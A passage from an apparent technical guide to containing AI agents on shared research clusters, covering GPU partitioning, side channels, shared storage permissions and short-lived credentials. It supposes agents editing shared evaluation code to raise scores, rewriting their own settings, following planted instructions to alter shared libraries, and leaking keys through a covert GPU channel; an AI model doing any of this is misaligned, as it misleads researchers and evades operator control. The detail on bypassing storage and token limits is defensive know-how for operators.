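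MIG divides the hardware itself. NVIDIA advertises up to seven instances on a GPU, each "fully isolated" with its own memory, cache and compute cores. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, tested this on a 40 GB A100, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2020. They split it into two equal instances, ran an image-recognition model at its highest sustainable speed in one, and counted how often it missed its deadlines as they gradually increased the load in the other. They concluded that MIG provides a high level of isolation. Their test covered timing and did not look for leaked data.

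| | Time-slicing | MPS | MIG | Whole GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Jobs take turns | Shared, with optional caps | Separate units | One job has all units |
| Memory | Separate addresses, no cap for each job | Separate addresses, optional caps | Separate, fixed amount | One job has all of it |
| Cache | Shared | Shared | Mostly separate | One job has all of it |
| Faults | Not reliably separated | One job's fault can end others | Separate | Separate |
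| Driver | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared with other jobs on the node |

On GPUs that don't support MIG, operators can limit jobs with software such as HAMi-core, a library inside the job's container that intercepts CUDA calls and refuses those that would exceed the job's quota. It prevents an ordinary training program from taking too much memory. But it runs inside the job it is supposed to limit, so it offers less protection against a program that tries to avoid it. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, it guards against mistakes. With MIG, the hardware enforces the limits from outside the job.

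Switching a GPU into MIG mode requires administrator rights, and an A100 must also be reset. By default, only root can create and delete instances, although the operator can extend that right to other accounts. An agent should not have that right, because it could delete an instance that another user was waiting for and make a larger one for itself. Operators should also wait until a GPU is idle before they rearrange its instances. Vulners' *CVE-2026-24197* describes a driver flaw that could corrupt data or freeze the GPU during this step.

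### A one-billion-parameter model on a 40 GB A100

Suppose the agent trains a model with one billion parameters, using the common optimizer Adam. For each parameter, the GPU stores the weight, its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and two running averages that Adam uses to choose the size of the change. At four bytes each, that comes to 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 GB in total.

Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the program keeps until it has computed the gradients. Their size depends on how much text the model processes at once. The table shows the largest model that would fit in each instance if activations took no space.

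| Instance | Share of compute units | Number per A100 | Largest model, before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GB | 1/7 | 7 | 0.31 billion parameters |
| 10 GB | 2/7 | 3 | 0.63 billion |
| 20 GB | 3/7 | 2 | 1.25 billion |
| 40 GB (whole GPU) | 7/7 | 1 | 2.5 billion |

The one-billion-parameter model may fit in a 20 GB instance, which would leave about 4 GB for activations and CUDA overhead, so the agent would probably have to process short texts in small batches. Two such jobs can share the GPU. A 5 GB instance is far too small for this kind of training, but it could suit a method that uses less memory by freezing the original weights and training only a small set of new ones, since the frozen weights take 2 GB at two bytes each.

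Splitting the GPU this way loses some speed. Two 20 GB instances with three sevenths of the compute units each leave one seventh idle. Martín and colleagues found that the throughput of a large image model rose in proportion to the compute units in its instance. If training scales the same way, a job that takes 12 hours on a whole A100 would take 12 × 7/3 = 28 hours in one of these instances. Two such jobs running side by side would both finish after 28 hours, whereas running them one after the other on the whole GPU would take 24. An operator can use the idle seventh by splitting the units four to three, and one job would then finish in 21 hours.

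MIG is therefore a poor choice for long training runs that can keep a whole GPU busy. It helps more with the short tests that agents often run. An A100 split into seven 5 GB instances could run seven tests at once, and none could use memory assigned to another.

### Why multi-GPU training needs whole GPUs

The fine-tuning job in the earlier examples uses two GPUs, which process different training data and have to combine their gradients after every step. Programs normally do this with NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs. NVIDIA's guide lists NCCL as unsupported with MIG, so the job cannot simply replace its two GPUs with two MIG instances.

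According to the guide, MIG also restricts more direct methods. Since version 570 of the driver, instances on the same GPU can transfer data directly to each other's memory, but instances on different GPUs cannot. Processes in separate GPU instances also can't use CUDA's usual mechanism for sharing GPU memory. According to RAPIDS's *Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)*, this rules out NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and forces programs to use slower routes. AWS tells customers to use whole GPUs for training that depends on communication between GPUs. Virtual machines don't remove the restriction, since NVIDIA's *Peer-To-Peer (P2P) CUDA Transfers* excludes virtual GPUs that use MIG.

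The network is one remaining route between instances. In *A100 MIG inter-instance communication*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum from before version 570, a respondent explains that instances could exchange training data over network cards with direct access to GPU memory. The respondent says this is much less efficient than using a larger instance or a whole GPU, and suggests disabling MIG on some of the system's GPUs.

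A mixed cluster of this kind suits agents because they can test a script in a small instance and then request whole GPUs for the final run. The agent also needs at least one short test on whole GPUs, because the part of the script that combines gradients from two GPUs can't run normally inside an instance. The operator can't change the mix for each job, because the administrator has to delete every instance on a GPU before turning MIG off.

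### What leaks between instances

MIG does not divide every part of the GPU. One undivided part is a cache of recent address translations, which saves the GPU from looking up the page tables for every memory read. Zhang and colleagues showed that all instances share the last level of this cache and that two programs could use it as a covert channel, a hidden way to pass information. Gu and colleagues later found some leakage between the separated parts of the ordinary cache.

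NVIDIA's GH200 module joins a CPU and a GPU and automatically moves frequently used data between their memories. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found in *PAGE404* that all GPU instances also share the hardware counters that track this use and the driver code that moves the data. Both affect how long a move takes, which a program in a neighbouring instance can measure.

They assumed the strictest separation available on that machine. The observer and the victim were in separate containers, each with its own MIG instance, and the observer had only an ordinary user's rights.

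| What the observer tried to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Receive hidden messages from another instance | 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors |
| Recognize which of 25 sample GPU programs was running | About 94% correct |
| Recognize which of 20 language models was running | Up to 94% correct |
| Recognize which of 25 processor benchmarks was running | Up to 89% correct |
| Estimate the length of the text a model processed | Wrong by 4.6 tokens on average |

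The third and fifth results have limits. The observer picked from a known list of 20 models after studying recordings of each. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues made those recordings at one cloud provider and tested them at another, accuracy fell to 72%, compared with 5% for random guessing. They estimated text lengths from 20 prompts to a single small model that handled one request at a time. Lengths would probably be harder to estimate on a busy service that mixes many requests. The fourth result is more surprising because the victim's program did not have to use the GPU.

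NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It replied that the side-channel leakage is coarse and that untrusted customers do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that the observer and the victim don't need to share an NVLink connection. NVIDIA's point about coarse leakage is reasonable for the attempts to recognize programs, which reveal neither prompts nor weights. It does not apply to the hidden messages, which can carry any data the sender chooses.

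When an agent's job shares a GPU with another user's, either job could learn roughly what the other is running. This matters little on many university clusters, because Slurm shows everyone's job names by default. On a cluster with confidential projects, even the choice of model may be sensitive.

Hidden messages need a cooperating program in each instance, so they are no threat to a neighbour who runs only ordinary software. They matter when a site relies on a network policy to keep data inside a job, as in `mylab-agent`. Planted code in the agent's job could pass data to a second program on the same GPU that does have network access. At 8,500 bits per second, it could send a 40-character API key in less than a twentieth of a second and about 46 MB in twelve hours. The weights of a one-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, would take around 22 days, so the job's time limit protects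 large models from this channel but not keys.

The measurements come from the GH200 and don't show that an A100 has the same weakness. Operators can't repair the weakness themselves. Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose that NVIDIA divide the counters among the instances and separate the driver's work for each. Until then, a site can put users who must not learn about each other on different machines. Separate GPUs in the same machine may not be enough, because their jobs would still share the driver.

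Rowhammer attacks alter data in GPU memory instead of observing it. They flip stored bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. In their review, Nazaraliyev and colleagues describe two attacks that corrupt a GPU's page tables to gain higher privileges, and another that succeeds on GPUs with error correction. These results matter for shared GPUs because page tables keep one program's memory apart from another's.

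### GPU memory across a rack

In most clusters, a job can reach GPU memory only on its own nodes. Rack-scale systems such as NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, however, connect 72 GPUs in 18 machines through NVLink, so a program on one machine can read and write the memory of a GPU in another almost as if both were in the same computer. This helps with models too large for a single machine, but it also means that running a separate operating-system kernel on each machine is no longer enough to isolate GPU memory.

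NVIDIA handles the separation with a service called IMEX, which runs on every machine in the group. A program first has to offer a region of its GPU memory for sharing. A program on another machine can then connect to that region if both programs have access to the same IMEX channel. Linux represents each channel as a device file, so the scheduler can grant or withhold access to a channel much as it does for a GPU.

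Suppose the agent's job runs on machines 1 and 2, and another user's job runs on machines 3 and 4. If Slurm gives the first job channel 5 and the second job channel 6, neither can connect to memory that the other has shared. Slurm has a plugin that assigns channels this way. A simpler setup gives every job the same channel, which is fine when a single user has the rack but removes this barrier between users. For stronger separation, an operator can divide the NVLink network so that it doesn't connect the two groups of GPUs. This takes more planning, because a large job can then use only the GPUs in its own group.

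MIG doesn't let users share such a rack more finely. NVIDIA tells users to disable MIG if they need full NVLink transfers, so an agent that trains across machines needs whole GPUs.

### Files, keys and new jobs

Suppose the agent's job runs in a 5 GB instance under the researcher's account. It cannot take memory or compute units from the job in the next instance, and a crash on the GPU should not affect that other job. But the agent's job still has all of the researcher's access to files, keys and the network, and it can copy a dataset or delete a colleague's checkpoints without using a GPU. A smaller instance therefore reduces the job's effect on other GPU jobs but does not protect the researcher from it.

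The agent can also submit more jobs, and MIG can make it harder to set limits on this. Slurm treats MIG instances as ordinary GPUs, so the earlier limit of two GPUs for each user of `ai_agents` would count two 5 GB instances the same as two whole A100s, which have seven times the compute units. Under that limit, an agent running small tests on these instances can use only a fraction of one GPU. If the operator raises the limit to fourteen so that the agent can run more tests, the agent could also request fourteen whole GPUs. The operator can avoid this by setting a separate limit in Slurm for each type of GPU or instance.

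In one common Kubernetes configuration, NVIDIA's plugin lists each MIG instance size under its own resource name. The quota of two GPUs in `mylab-agent` then covers only whole GPUs, and the agent can use as many MIG instances as are free. To prevent this, the administrator has to add a quota for each instance size and set it to zero for the sizes that agents should not use.

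## Shared storage mounts

The nodes of a typical cluster all mount the same file systems, which attaches them to each node's directory tree so programs can use the files as if they were local. The file server usually allows or refuses an operation according to the UID that the node sends, so a job running under the researcher's account can change any file she can change. These files often include datasets, software and checkpoints that the job only needs to read, and other people's later jobs may depend on them.

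### Why every node has the same files

The scheduler picks a job's node shortly before the job starts, so the researcher can't know in advance which node will need her data. With shared storage, every node can read the dataset, several nodes can train on it together, and a job that stops on one node can resume on another from its last checkpoint. Copying a two-terabyte dataset to a node instead would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, while the median agent job at Harvard lasted just over three minutes.

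Many clusters use a parallel file system, which spreads files over several servers so that many nodes can read them at once. According to HPCwire (2023), parallel file systems such as GPFS and Lustre hold petabytes or exabytes of data. NFS, the Network File System, is an older and simpler protocol that many sites use for home directories.

### From a UID to a permission

When a training program opens a file over NFS, the node sends the server a request with the user's UID and group numbers. Under the default method, AUTH_SYS, the server accepts these numbers without proof. IBM's *NFS V4 host authentication* explains that the client machine checks who the user is at login, and the server relies on the result. According to Red Hat's *The AUTH_SYS authentication method*, a user with UID 1000 on the node gets the same access the server gives UID 1000, so user and group numbers must match across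 the cluster.

The server then checks the file's permissions. Each file has an owner and a group, with separate rights to read, write and execute for the owner, the group and everyone else. An access control list (ACL) adds entries for other users and groups. In the Lustre manual's example, the user `phil` has a directory that his group can only read, and he adds an entry that lets one other user, `chirag`, write to it.

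Permission to delete a file comes from the directory that contains it. An agent that can write to a dataset's directories can normally delete or replace the files in them, even if the files are read-only, so the directories need protection too.

AUTH_SYS can carry only 16 groups per user. Some servers get around this by looking up the user's groups themselves, according to Tribblix's *NFSSEC(7)*, a Unix manual page. On other servers, an agent account with one group for each project could lose access to some of its projects.

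### When a node reports the wrong UID

The kernel supplies the UID that a node reports, so an ordinary program can't choose it, but a program with root access can switch to any UID. Oracle warns that anyone with root access on a client can easily defeat AUTH_SYS, and Red Hat notes that a misconfigured client can also report the wrong user. A job that gains root access on one node through a flaw in the GPU driver may therefore reach every user's files on the shared storage, including those of people with no jobs on that node.

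Root squashing is a partial defence. The server treats requests from a client's root user as coming from an unprivileged user, so root on a node cannot change system files on the server. But a program with root access can switch to a colleague's UID before sending a request, and the Lustre manual states that root squashing does not protect one user's files from another. Disabling root squashing is riskier still, and Red Hat's *Creating files as root on krb5-secured NFS* warns that doing so effectively gives an unauthenticated root user on the client the server's superuser rights.

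Root squashing can also interfere with the scheduler. Thomas (2025), who administers a Lustre system, suspected that it was making Slurm jobs fail. The Slurm process that sets up a job's output runs as root, so it reached the file server as the unprivileged user 99 and could not enter closed directories. Opening those directories to everyone would let the jobs run but also let every agent on the cluster enter.

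With Kerberos, the server no longer relies on the node to identify the user. The user logs in to a central service and receives a ticket, a temporary encrypted credential that the server can verify. A malicious client can't impersonate a user without that user's credentials, according to Red Hat's *The AUTH_GSS authentication method*. The `krb5` setting only verifies identity, `krb5i` also detects altered data, and `krb5p` encrypts the traffic as well. Each added protection reduces performance.

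Anyone with root on a node could still steal tickets, but only those of users whose jobs are running there. Tickets also expire, so the site needs a way to renew them for jobs that wait or run for days. Kerberos does not restrict an agent that runs under the researcher's account, because the agent uses her valid ticket.

### Node maps and subdirectory mounts

Lustre can limit which files a client machine can reach, regardless of the UID the machine sends. It does this with node maps, which are sets of rules for groups of client machines that the servers normally recognize by network address. A node map translates the UIDs from those machines into UIDs on the file system, and it can replace or refuse any that it does not list. It can also restrict the machines to one subdirectory. An example from the Sanger Institute (2021), a British genomics centre, maps every user to UID 32769 and allows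 mounts only of the `project25` directory. Even a program with root access on such a machine could reach only `project25`, with the rights of UID 32769.

A client can also mount only a subdirectory, as AWS's *Mounting specific filesets* describes. This hides the other directories from ordinary programs, but root on the client could mount them. With a node map, the server enforces the restriction instead.

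Older versions of Lustre allowed only one subdirectory per node map, which was awkward for a job with its dataset and output in different places. Version 2.17 allows a main subdirectory and up to 255 others, each of which can be read-only (Vef and Buisson, 2025, *Lustre Nodemap Update*). An operator could give the agents' nodes a writable directory for output and a read-only one for datasets.

Version 2.17 also has short-lived node maps for uses such as compute jobs. Each one inherits a parent map's rules and by default can only tighten them. A site could write a script to create one for each job. These maps exist only in the servers' memory, so they disappear if a server restarts or somebody changes the permanent maps. The job's node would then presumably return to the parent's rules, so the parent should already be fairly strict.

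A program with root access might try to use the network address of a machine with broader access. Lustre can prevent this with a secret key for each node map. If the address and the key belong to different maps, the servers refuse the connection (Buisson, 2025, *Changing nodemap membership paradigms*). The key identifies a machine rather than a user, so root on a machine with the right key can still use any UID that the map allows. If the operator removes a key from the servers, new connections fail, but existing sessions can continue for up to seven days by default. The manual suggests that renewing sessions every hour may be reasonable.

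A Lustre client machine can belong to only one tenant at a time, which *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (The Lustre Collective, 2026) lists as a remaining problem. An agent's job and a researcher's job on the same node share its node map, so node maps work best when agents have their own nodes. Buisson describes a newer method, still in development in 2025, that identifies clients by key instead of address. The Lustre Collective expects this to let one machine hold mounts for several tenants, which would suit containers.

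### What a training job can change

Laboratories often let every member write to project directories so that people can work together. A fine-tuning job then has write access to many files that it only needs to read, or does not need at all.

| Shared files | What the job needs | What a change does to later jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | To read it | They train on different data, often without an error |
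| Software environment | To load it | They run the changed code under their own accounts |
| Evaluation code | To run it | Their scores may be wrong or no longer comparable |
| Other runs' checkpoints | Usually nothing | They resume from the wrong weights or fail to start |

A Python program loads its libraries from the shared environment each time it starts. If the agent upgrades a library to fix its own script, every job that starts afterwards gets the new version, including a colleague's job that has been queued for two days. The colleague may see an unfamiliar error, or a slightly different result that she attributes to her own experiment.

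Code in a shared environment runs with the UID of whoever starts the job. If a planted instruction leads an agent to alter a shared library, the altered code can open a colleague's private files the next time she uses the library. The agent then gains authority over files it has no permission to read. Giving the agent a separate account does not prevent this if that account can write to the shared environment. Checkpoints can carry the same risk, because some formats can contain code that runs when a program loads them.

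An agent that has to raise a test score may also find it easier to change the evaluation code than to improve the model. If ten researchers use the same script, one edit changes all their scores. Their jobs still finish normally, so it may be weeks before anyone notices.

### Containers that mount everything

Containers on Purdue's Gilbreth cluster mount home, project and scratch storage with write access, so Purdue RCAC warns that they do not protect the user's real files. Gilbreth runs containers with Apptainer, which normally keeps the user's UID the same inside and outside the container, so the file server allows the same changes from both.

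According to *Sandbox vs. Apptainer Containers*, from a rival tool's documentation, Apptainer's designers wanted research software to run the same way on different clusters and favoured "integration over isolation". By default, Apptainer mounts the user's home directory in the container, including her SSH keys. The `--containall` option provides an empty home directory and a private temporary directory instead, but whoever submits the job has to request it.

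A site can't always enforce stricter settings through Apptainer either. If the site lets ordinary users create Linux user namespaces, a user can compile her own copy of Apptainer with different settings, and so could an agent running under her account.

### One dataset and one output directory

Suppose the fine-tuning job should read `/lab/data/corpus`, write to `/lab/runs/17` and access nothing else. An operator can set these limits with access lists, container mounts or Kubernetes volumes. *Admin Hardening Options* distinguishes self-serve limits, which work only if the user follows the setup, from limits that an administrator enforces and the user can't bypass.

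With access lists, the job runs under the agent's own account, `alice_ai`. Two commands add the entries:

`setfacl -R -m u:alice_ai:rX /lab/data/corpus`

`setfacl -m u:alice_ai:rwx /lab/runs/17`

The first rule lets the agent's account read the dataset's files and enter its directories, and the second lets it create files in the output directory. The account also needs permission to pass through the directories above these, but not to write in them. The file server applies these rules on every node, so they also cover jobs that the agent submits through Slurm. The agent can't change the dataset's access list because its account doesn't own the dataset. Alice can change the list if she owns the dataset, and so could an agent running under her account.

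Access lists don't hide files that are open to everyone. The guide's example grants broader access than this one. It lets all of a laboratory's agents read the shared data, and it sets the agent's workspace to mode 2775, whose last digit lets everyone read the directory. Mode 2770 would keep other users out.

With container mounts, the job's configuration lists only two directories:

`/lab/data/corpus:/data:ro`

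`/lab/runs/17:/output`

The program can access the software in the container, the dataset at `/data` and the output directory at `/output`. It cannot write to `/data`, even if the job's UID has permission to change the original files. The kernel on the compute node enforces this, but the job's owner writes the configuration. She, or an agent under her account, can remove `:ro` or submit the job without a container. The limit is therefore voluntary unless the site controls how the container starts.

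CSCS gives a similar example for running the agent itself, with a read-only project directory and a writable output directory. The example also mounts three directories, none marked read-only, that hold the agent program's login, history and settings. The agent could change its own settings for the next session. Mounting the settings read-only would prevent that, although the program still needs write access to update its login.

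In Kubernetes, a persistent volume represents a piece of storage, and a persistent volume claim makes it available in one namespace. The administrator creates a volume for the dataset, another for the output, and a claim for each in the `mylab-agent` namespace. The pod specification names the two claims and the paths where the volumes should be mounted. The line `readOnly: true` protects the dataset from changes, but the agent writes the specification and could omit that line.

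The volume's access mode does not solve this, because Kubernetes uses it mainly to match claims with volumes. Even `ReadOnlyMany` does not by itself prevent writes after the mount. The administrator should therefore make the volume itself read-only, where the storage driver supports this, or use an admission policy that rejects pods without the line. The agent can't undo either measure unless it has permission to edit volumes or policies. As with Secrets, a job can use any claim in its Kubernetes namespace, so `mylab-agent` should contain no other claims.

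In the container-based clusters that the Lustre Collective describes, every node mounts the whole file system, and a storage driver passes individual directories into the containers. Only Kubernetes and the containers restrict a job to the directories it was given, so a job that escapes its container may reach the rest of the storage. A node map on the agents' nodes would limit the damage.

| Method | Who enforces it | Who can undo it | What else the job can see |
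|---|---|---|---|
| Separate UID and access lists | File server | The files' owner or an administrator | Files open to everyone |
| Container mounts | Kernel on the compute node | The job's owner, unless the site controls the container | The container's own files |
| Kubernetes volumes, read-only by policy | API server and compute node | An administrator | The container's own files |
| Lustre node map | File servers | An administrator | Other files in the directories that the map allows |

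Access lists and container mounts work well together. If the agent runs a job without the container, the access lists still protect the dataset, and if a colleague leaves a file open to everyone, the container hides it. The output directory should also have a storage quota, because a job that saves checkpoints too often can fill a shared file system. Lustre can set a quota for one directory, although jobs can exceed it somewhat because the nodes buffer data before writing it.

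### What narrower mounts cost

Many jobs can read the same dataset through read-only mounts, usually without extra copies. A program that changes its input, for example by converting a dataset in place, needs its own copy. If 20 agents each copied a two-terabyte dataset, the copies would take up 40 terabytes. Changing the program to read the original and write the converted version to its output directory avoids the need to copy the original.

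A laboratory may keep downloaded models in one shared cache so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. An agent that can write to this cache can change the models that other people load. If the cache is read-only, some programs fail because they expect to save a download or create a lock file. Giving each agent its own cache avoids both problems but takes up space. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so ten private copies would take 1.4 TB. A laboratory can keep common models in a shared read-only cache and give agents small private caches for the rest, but somebody has to maintain the shared one.

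Permissions need regular attention too. The `setfacl -R` command changes only files that already exist, so the agent may be unable to read data added later. A default entry on the directory fixes this for most new files. A researcher who uses `chmod` to remove the group's access can also remove the agent's by accident, because on a file with an extended access list, the group's digit sets the maximum rights of every named user and group.

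Mistakes with node maps can lock out whole machines. In a message to the mailing list lustre-discuss (2026), an administrator reported that clients could no longer mount a new file system after he turned node maps on, even though he had set the default map to trust their UIDs. The Lustre manual recommends changing node maps during maintenance, partly because changes take around ten seconds to reach all the servers. A lockout blocks legitimate work but doesn't itself expose data. However, people may respond by opening files to everyone, as some of the Harvard agents did.

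### Recovering from a bad write

A snapshot is a read-only record of a file system at one moment. It takes little space at first because it shares unchanged data with the live files. If the agent overwrites an evaluation script, the researcher can copy the old version back from a snapshot. Purdue keeps nightly snapshots of home directories for seven days, weekly ones for four weeks, and monthly ones for three months. If the researcher notices the change the next day, she loses at most a day of earlier edits. After two weeks she needs a weekly snapshot, and after about three months there may be no good copy left.

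Snapshots don't protect a file that someone creates and deletes between two snapshots. Restoring one also doesn't repair the results of jobs that already used the altered script. The researcher has to find out which files changed and which jobs read them. Lustre can log file access, which makes this easier if the agent has its own UID and the site has turned the log on.

Many sites have no snapshots of scratch storage, where training jobs usually save their checkpoints. Purdue does not back up scratch and deletes files there after 60 days without use, but its settings for Claude Code direct the agent to write to scratch. This keeps the agent away from home and project files, but a checkpoint it deletes by mistake may be impossible to recover. Researchers should therefore copy important checkpoints to storage that the agent can't write to.

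Object storage, which programs access through web requests instead of a mount, can keep older versions of each file. With versioning on, a job that overwrites `model.pt` leaves the previous version in place, and an ordinary deletion only hides the file. Versioning can recover more than a nightly snapshot because it keeps every completed upload, but frequent checkpoints then take up a lot of space. A job that overwrites a 16 GB checkpoint every hour leaves 192 GB of versions after twelve hours. The site can delete old versions automatically after a set time. Amazon S3 requires a separate permission to permanently delete a particular version, so a job's temporary key can allow new uploads without letting the job destroy old versions.

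## Credentials limited to one job

A credential is a password, key or token that a program presents to show that it may use a service. A job's UID is recognized only on the cluster, so the job's authority over outside storage and websites depends on the credentials it carries. These are usually the researcher's own, which allow everything she can do on a service, often have no expiry date, and work for anyone who has a copy. A credential limited to one job would allow only what that job needs and stop working soon after the job ended. Kubernetes and some storage services can issue such credentials, but a Slurm token always gives its holder the account's full authority over the scheduler.

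### What a job carries

When the fine-tuning job starts under the researcher's account, it may find all of these:

| Secret | Usual place | What it often allows |
|---|---|---|
| Key for object storage | Environment variable or home directory | Reading, changing and deleting all of the laboratory's stored data |
| Token for a model hub, a website for sharing model weights | Environment variable or home directory | Downloading restricted models and changing the researcher's own |
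| Token for an experiment tracker, a service that records each run's settings and scores | Environment variable or home directory | Reading and changing all her runs |
| SSH key | Home directory | Logging in to other machines as her |
| Access to the scheduler | MUNGE on the node, or a token in an environment variable | Submitting and cancelling jobs as her |

An environment variable is a named piece of text that a program passes on to every program it starts. By default, `sbatch` copies the variables from the session it runs in, so a storage key the researcher set on the login node reaches the training program. Tools for model hubs and experiment trackers also often save a login in a file in her home directory and read it automatically afterwards, so she may not know a job is using it.

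The job needs a key for its data and a token for reporting its scores. It also needs a token for the model hub, unless the researcher downloads the model beforehand. It never needs the SSH key.

### Four limits on a credential

A credential can restrict which actions it allows, which resources it covers, how long it works and which job may use it. For run 17, whose output goes to its own directory, the difference might look like this:

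| Limit | The laboratory's usual storage key | A key for run 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Read, write and delete | Read the dataset, add files to the output |
| Resources | All stored data | `corpus` and `runs/17` |
| Time | Until someone deletes the key | One hour, with renewal while the job runs |
| Job | Anyone with a copy | Run 17 |

If a job's key can't delete anything, a bug in the training script's cleanup code can't destroy the dataset. An expiry time wouldn't prevent that, because a program can delete a dataset within minutes, but it makes the key useless to someone who finds it in an old log.

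Restricting a key to one job is the hardest part. Most keys and tokens are bearer credentials, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. A service can refuse a token once its job has ended, but a thief can use a copy until then. To prevent that, the service must also check where the request comes from or require proof that the sender has a particular private key. Malicious code planted in the job can still pass these checks, because it runs in the right place and can read whatever the training program can.

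### Kubernetes tokens for one pod

Kubernetes once gave service accounts tokens with no expiry date. *KEP-1205* (2019), the Kubernetes proposal that replaced them, lists several of their weaknesses. A service that received a token could use it to impersonate the sender elsewhere, and a stolen token worked for as long as the service account existed.

Under the newer system, the kubelet asks the API server for a token for a particular pod and puts it in a file in that pod. The token specifies the service account, the pod, an expiry time and an audience, which is the service that should accept it. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* gives an example in which a pod requests a two-hour token whose audience is `vault`, a store for secrets.

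Credentials limited to one job are useful even in `mylab-agent`, where the service account `runner` has no permissions and pods receive no token automatically. The fine-tuning pod can still request a token for a service that issues storage keys. That service checks which pod sent the request and returns a key for one dataset, and the pod gains no access to the API server.

A token stops working at the API server when it expires or when someone deletes its pod or service account. If deletion is slow, the token can remain valid for up to 60 seconds after the scheduled deletion time, according to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*. Operators can't cancel this kind of token individually, so they have to delete the pod.

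Services outside the cluster may keep accepting a pod's token after the pod is deleted, because they can check the token's signature with the cluster's public keys without contacting the API server. If the pod is deleted after ten minutes, such a service will accept its one-hour token for another 50 minutes. A service that needs to know whether the pod still exists has to query the API server.

A pod's existence doesn't prove that a request using its token came from that pod. Kubernetes now includes the node's name in the token, and Kubernetes' *KEP-4193* explains that an outside service can compare that name with the machine that sent the request. The comparison can expose a token stolen from another node, but it can't distinguish two pods on the same node. The API server does not check the node's name.

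Programs are meant to treat automatically added tokens as valid for about an hour, but by default the Kubernetes API server accepts them for up to a year, according to *kube apiserver*, the manual for version 1.35. The developers added this extension so that older programs that never reload their tokens would keep working. The token still fails once its pod is gone, but a thief who copies it at the start of a 48-hour job can use it for 48 hours instead of one. In its list of checks for Kubernetes clusters, the security company Tenable recommends turning the extension off. Tokens that a pod explicitly requests for another service keep the shorter lifetime.

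### Temporary storage keys

Large object-storage services can exchange a pod's token for a temporary storage key. Amazon's identity service, for example, checks the token's signature, looks up a role (a named set of permissions) that the service account may use, and returns a key with an expiry time. S3 checks the key's permissions on every request.

The request for a temporary key can include a policy that narrows the role further. If `mylab-agent` has one role for all its runs, the policy could limit run 17's key to reading `corpus` and writing to `runs/17`. But a job that requests its own key can leave the policy out and get everything the role allows, so a service outside the job should make the request. That service also has to check the pod's identity, because all the jobs in `mylab-agent` use the same service account.

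Deleting the pod doesn't cancel its storage key, because S3 doesn't check whether the pod still exists. An administrator can block every key issued for the role before a certain time, but this also interrupts other jobs that use the role. Giving keys a short lifetime is usually the simpler protection.

Scientific computing has for some time used separate credentials for different tasks. *Addressing tokens dynamic generation, propagation, storage and renewal to secure the GlideinWMS* (2025) describes a system that runs jobs at many computing centres. The system uses different credentials for starting a job at a centre, joining the pool of machines and reaching storage. Each storage token belongs to a specific job. Someone who stole that token could reach the job's data but should not be able to start new jobs with it.

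### Identity without a stored secret

A job needs some way to prove its identity before it can receive a temporary key. Storing a password in the job would create another secret to steal. SPIFFE, a set of open standards for identifying running programs, avoids this. Its main software, SPIRE, has a central server and a small service on each node, which work as follows:

1. The node service proves to the server which machine it runs on, for example with a hardware security chip.
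2. The training program asks the node service for an identity through a local connection. It presents no credential.
3. The node service asks the kernel for the program's UID and asks Kubernetes which pod the program belongs to.
4. It compares the answers with properties that an administrator has registered, as SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains.
5. If they match, the program receives a signed identity document from the server. SPIRE can renew the document while the program runs.

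The document contains an identity such as "run 17", and other services can check the server's signature. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) notes that SPIFFE handles only authentication, so the storage service needs its own rules or a separate credential that carries permissions to determine what run 17 may do.

On Slurm, a program's UID is not enough to identify a single job. If the agent has a separate account, `alice_ai`, a service can tell its jobs from Alice's but can't tell run 17 from run 18. A guide from the security company Evertrust lists other properties that SPIRE can check, including a fingerprint of a program file, but for most training jobs that file is the Python interpreter, which is the same in every run. A Slurm site would probably need a plugin that finds a process's job number, and the scheduler would have to register each job when it starts and remove the registration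 when it ends.

*AIP* (2026), which proposes a different identity system for agents, argues that SPIRE requires too much infrastructure and issues certificates too slowly for short-lived agents. The infrastructure objection matters for a small university cluster that would have to run another server. The speed objection seems weaker for jobs, since even the Harvard agents' median job lasted over three minutes. Agent-specific standards are still at an early stage. *AIP* reviews four drafts from early 2026. One would link an agent's identity to its owner's, and another had only a placeholder in its authorization section.

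The three kinds of credential compare as follows:

| | Kubernetes token | Temporary storage key | SPIFFE identity document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | API server | Storage provider's identity service | SPIRE server |
| Who checks it | API server or the named audience | Storage service | Any service that trusts the SPIRE server |
| What ends it | Expiry, or deletion of the pod or account | Expiry, or a block on the whole role | Expiry |
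| Where its permissions come from | Roles bound to the service account | The storage role and any narrower policy | The receiving service's own rules |

### Slurm's web tokens

Slurm can accept JSON Web Tokens, which are short signed texts, alongside MUNGE. According to SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication*, a token must contain its creation time, expiry time and a user name. It can also contain the user's UID, groups and home directory. None of the documented fields restricts the token to certain actions, partitions or jobs. A program with Alice's token can therefore submit and cancel jobs as Alice, within the limits on her account.

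The tokens last 30 minutes by default, but a user can choose a different lifetime when she creates one. An agent running under her account could do the same and save the token for later. Administrators can prevent users from creating tokens. In *Configurable JWT Maximum Token Lifespan*, Maksymowsky (2022) asked for a setting to cap the lifetime, which Slurm lacked at the time. SchedMD suggested that administrators create the tokens with a script that sets the limit. Operators should check whether their version now has this setting.

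A token's short lifetime limits when a program can submit a job but not how long the job can run. Once Slurm has accepted the job, the job runs with all of the user's Linux permissions and no longer depends on the token. Someone who steals a token with five minutes left could start a job that reads the researcher's files for two days. The job can also submit more jobs without a token by using MUNGE or Slurm's own authentication on the compute node.

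Stolen tokens are also hard to cancel. SchedMD said in *Question about JWT authentication* (2021) that a site could not revoke one token without replacing the signing key for the whole cluster. Slurm also recorded only which user's token a program had used, so a log would not have shown which copy was stolen. SchedMD's *REST API Details* recommends short-lived tokens with frequent renewal.

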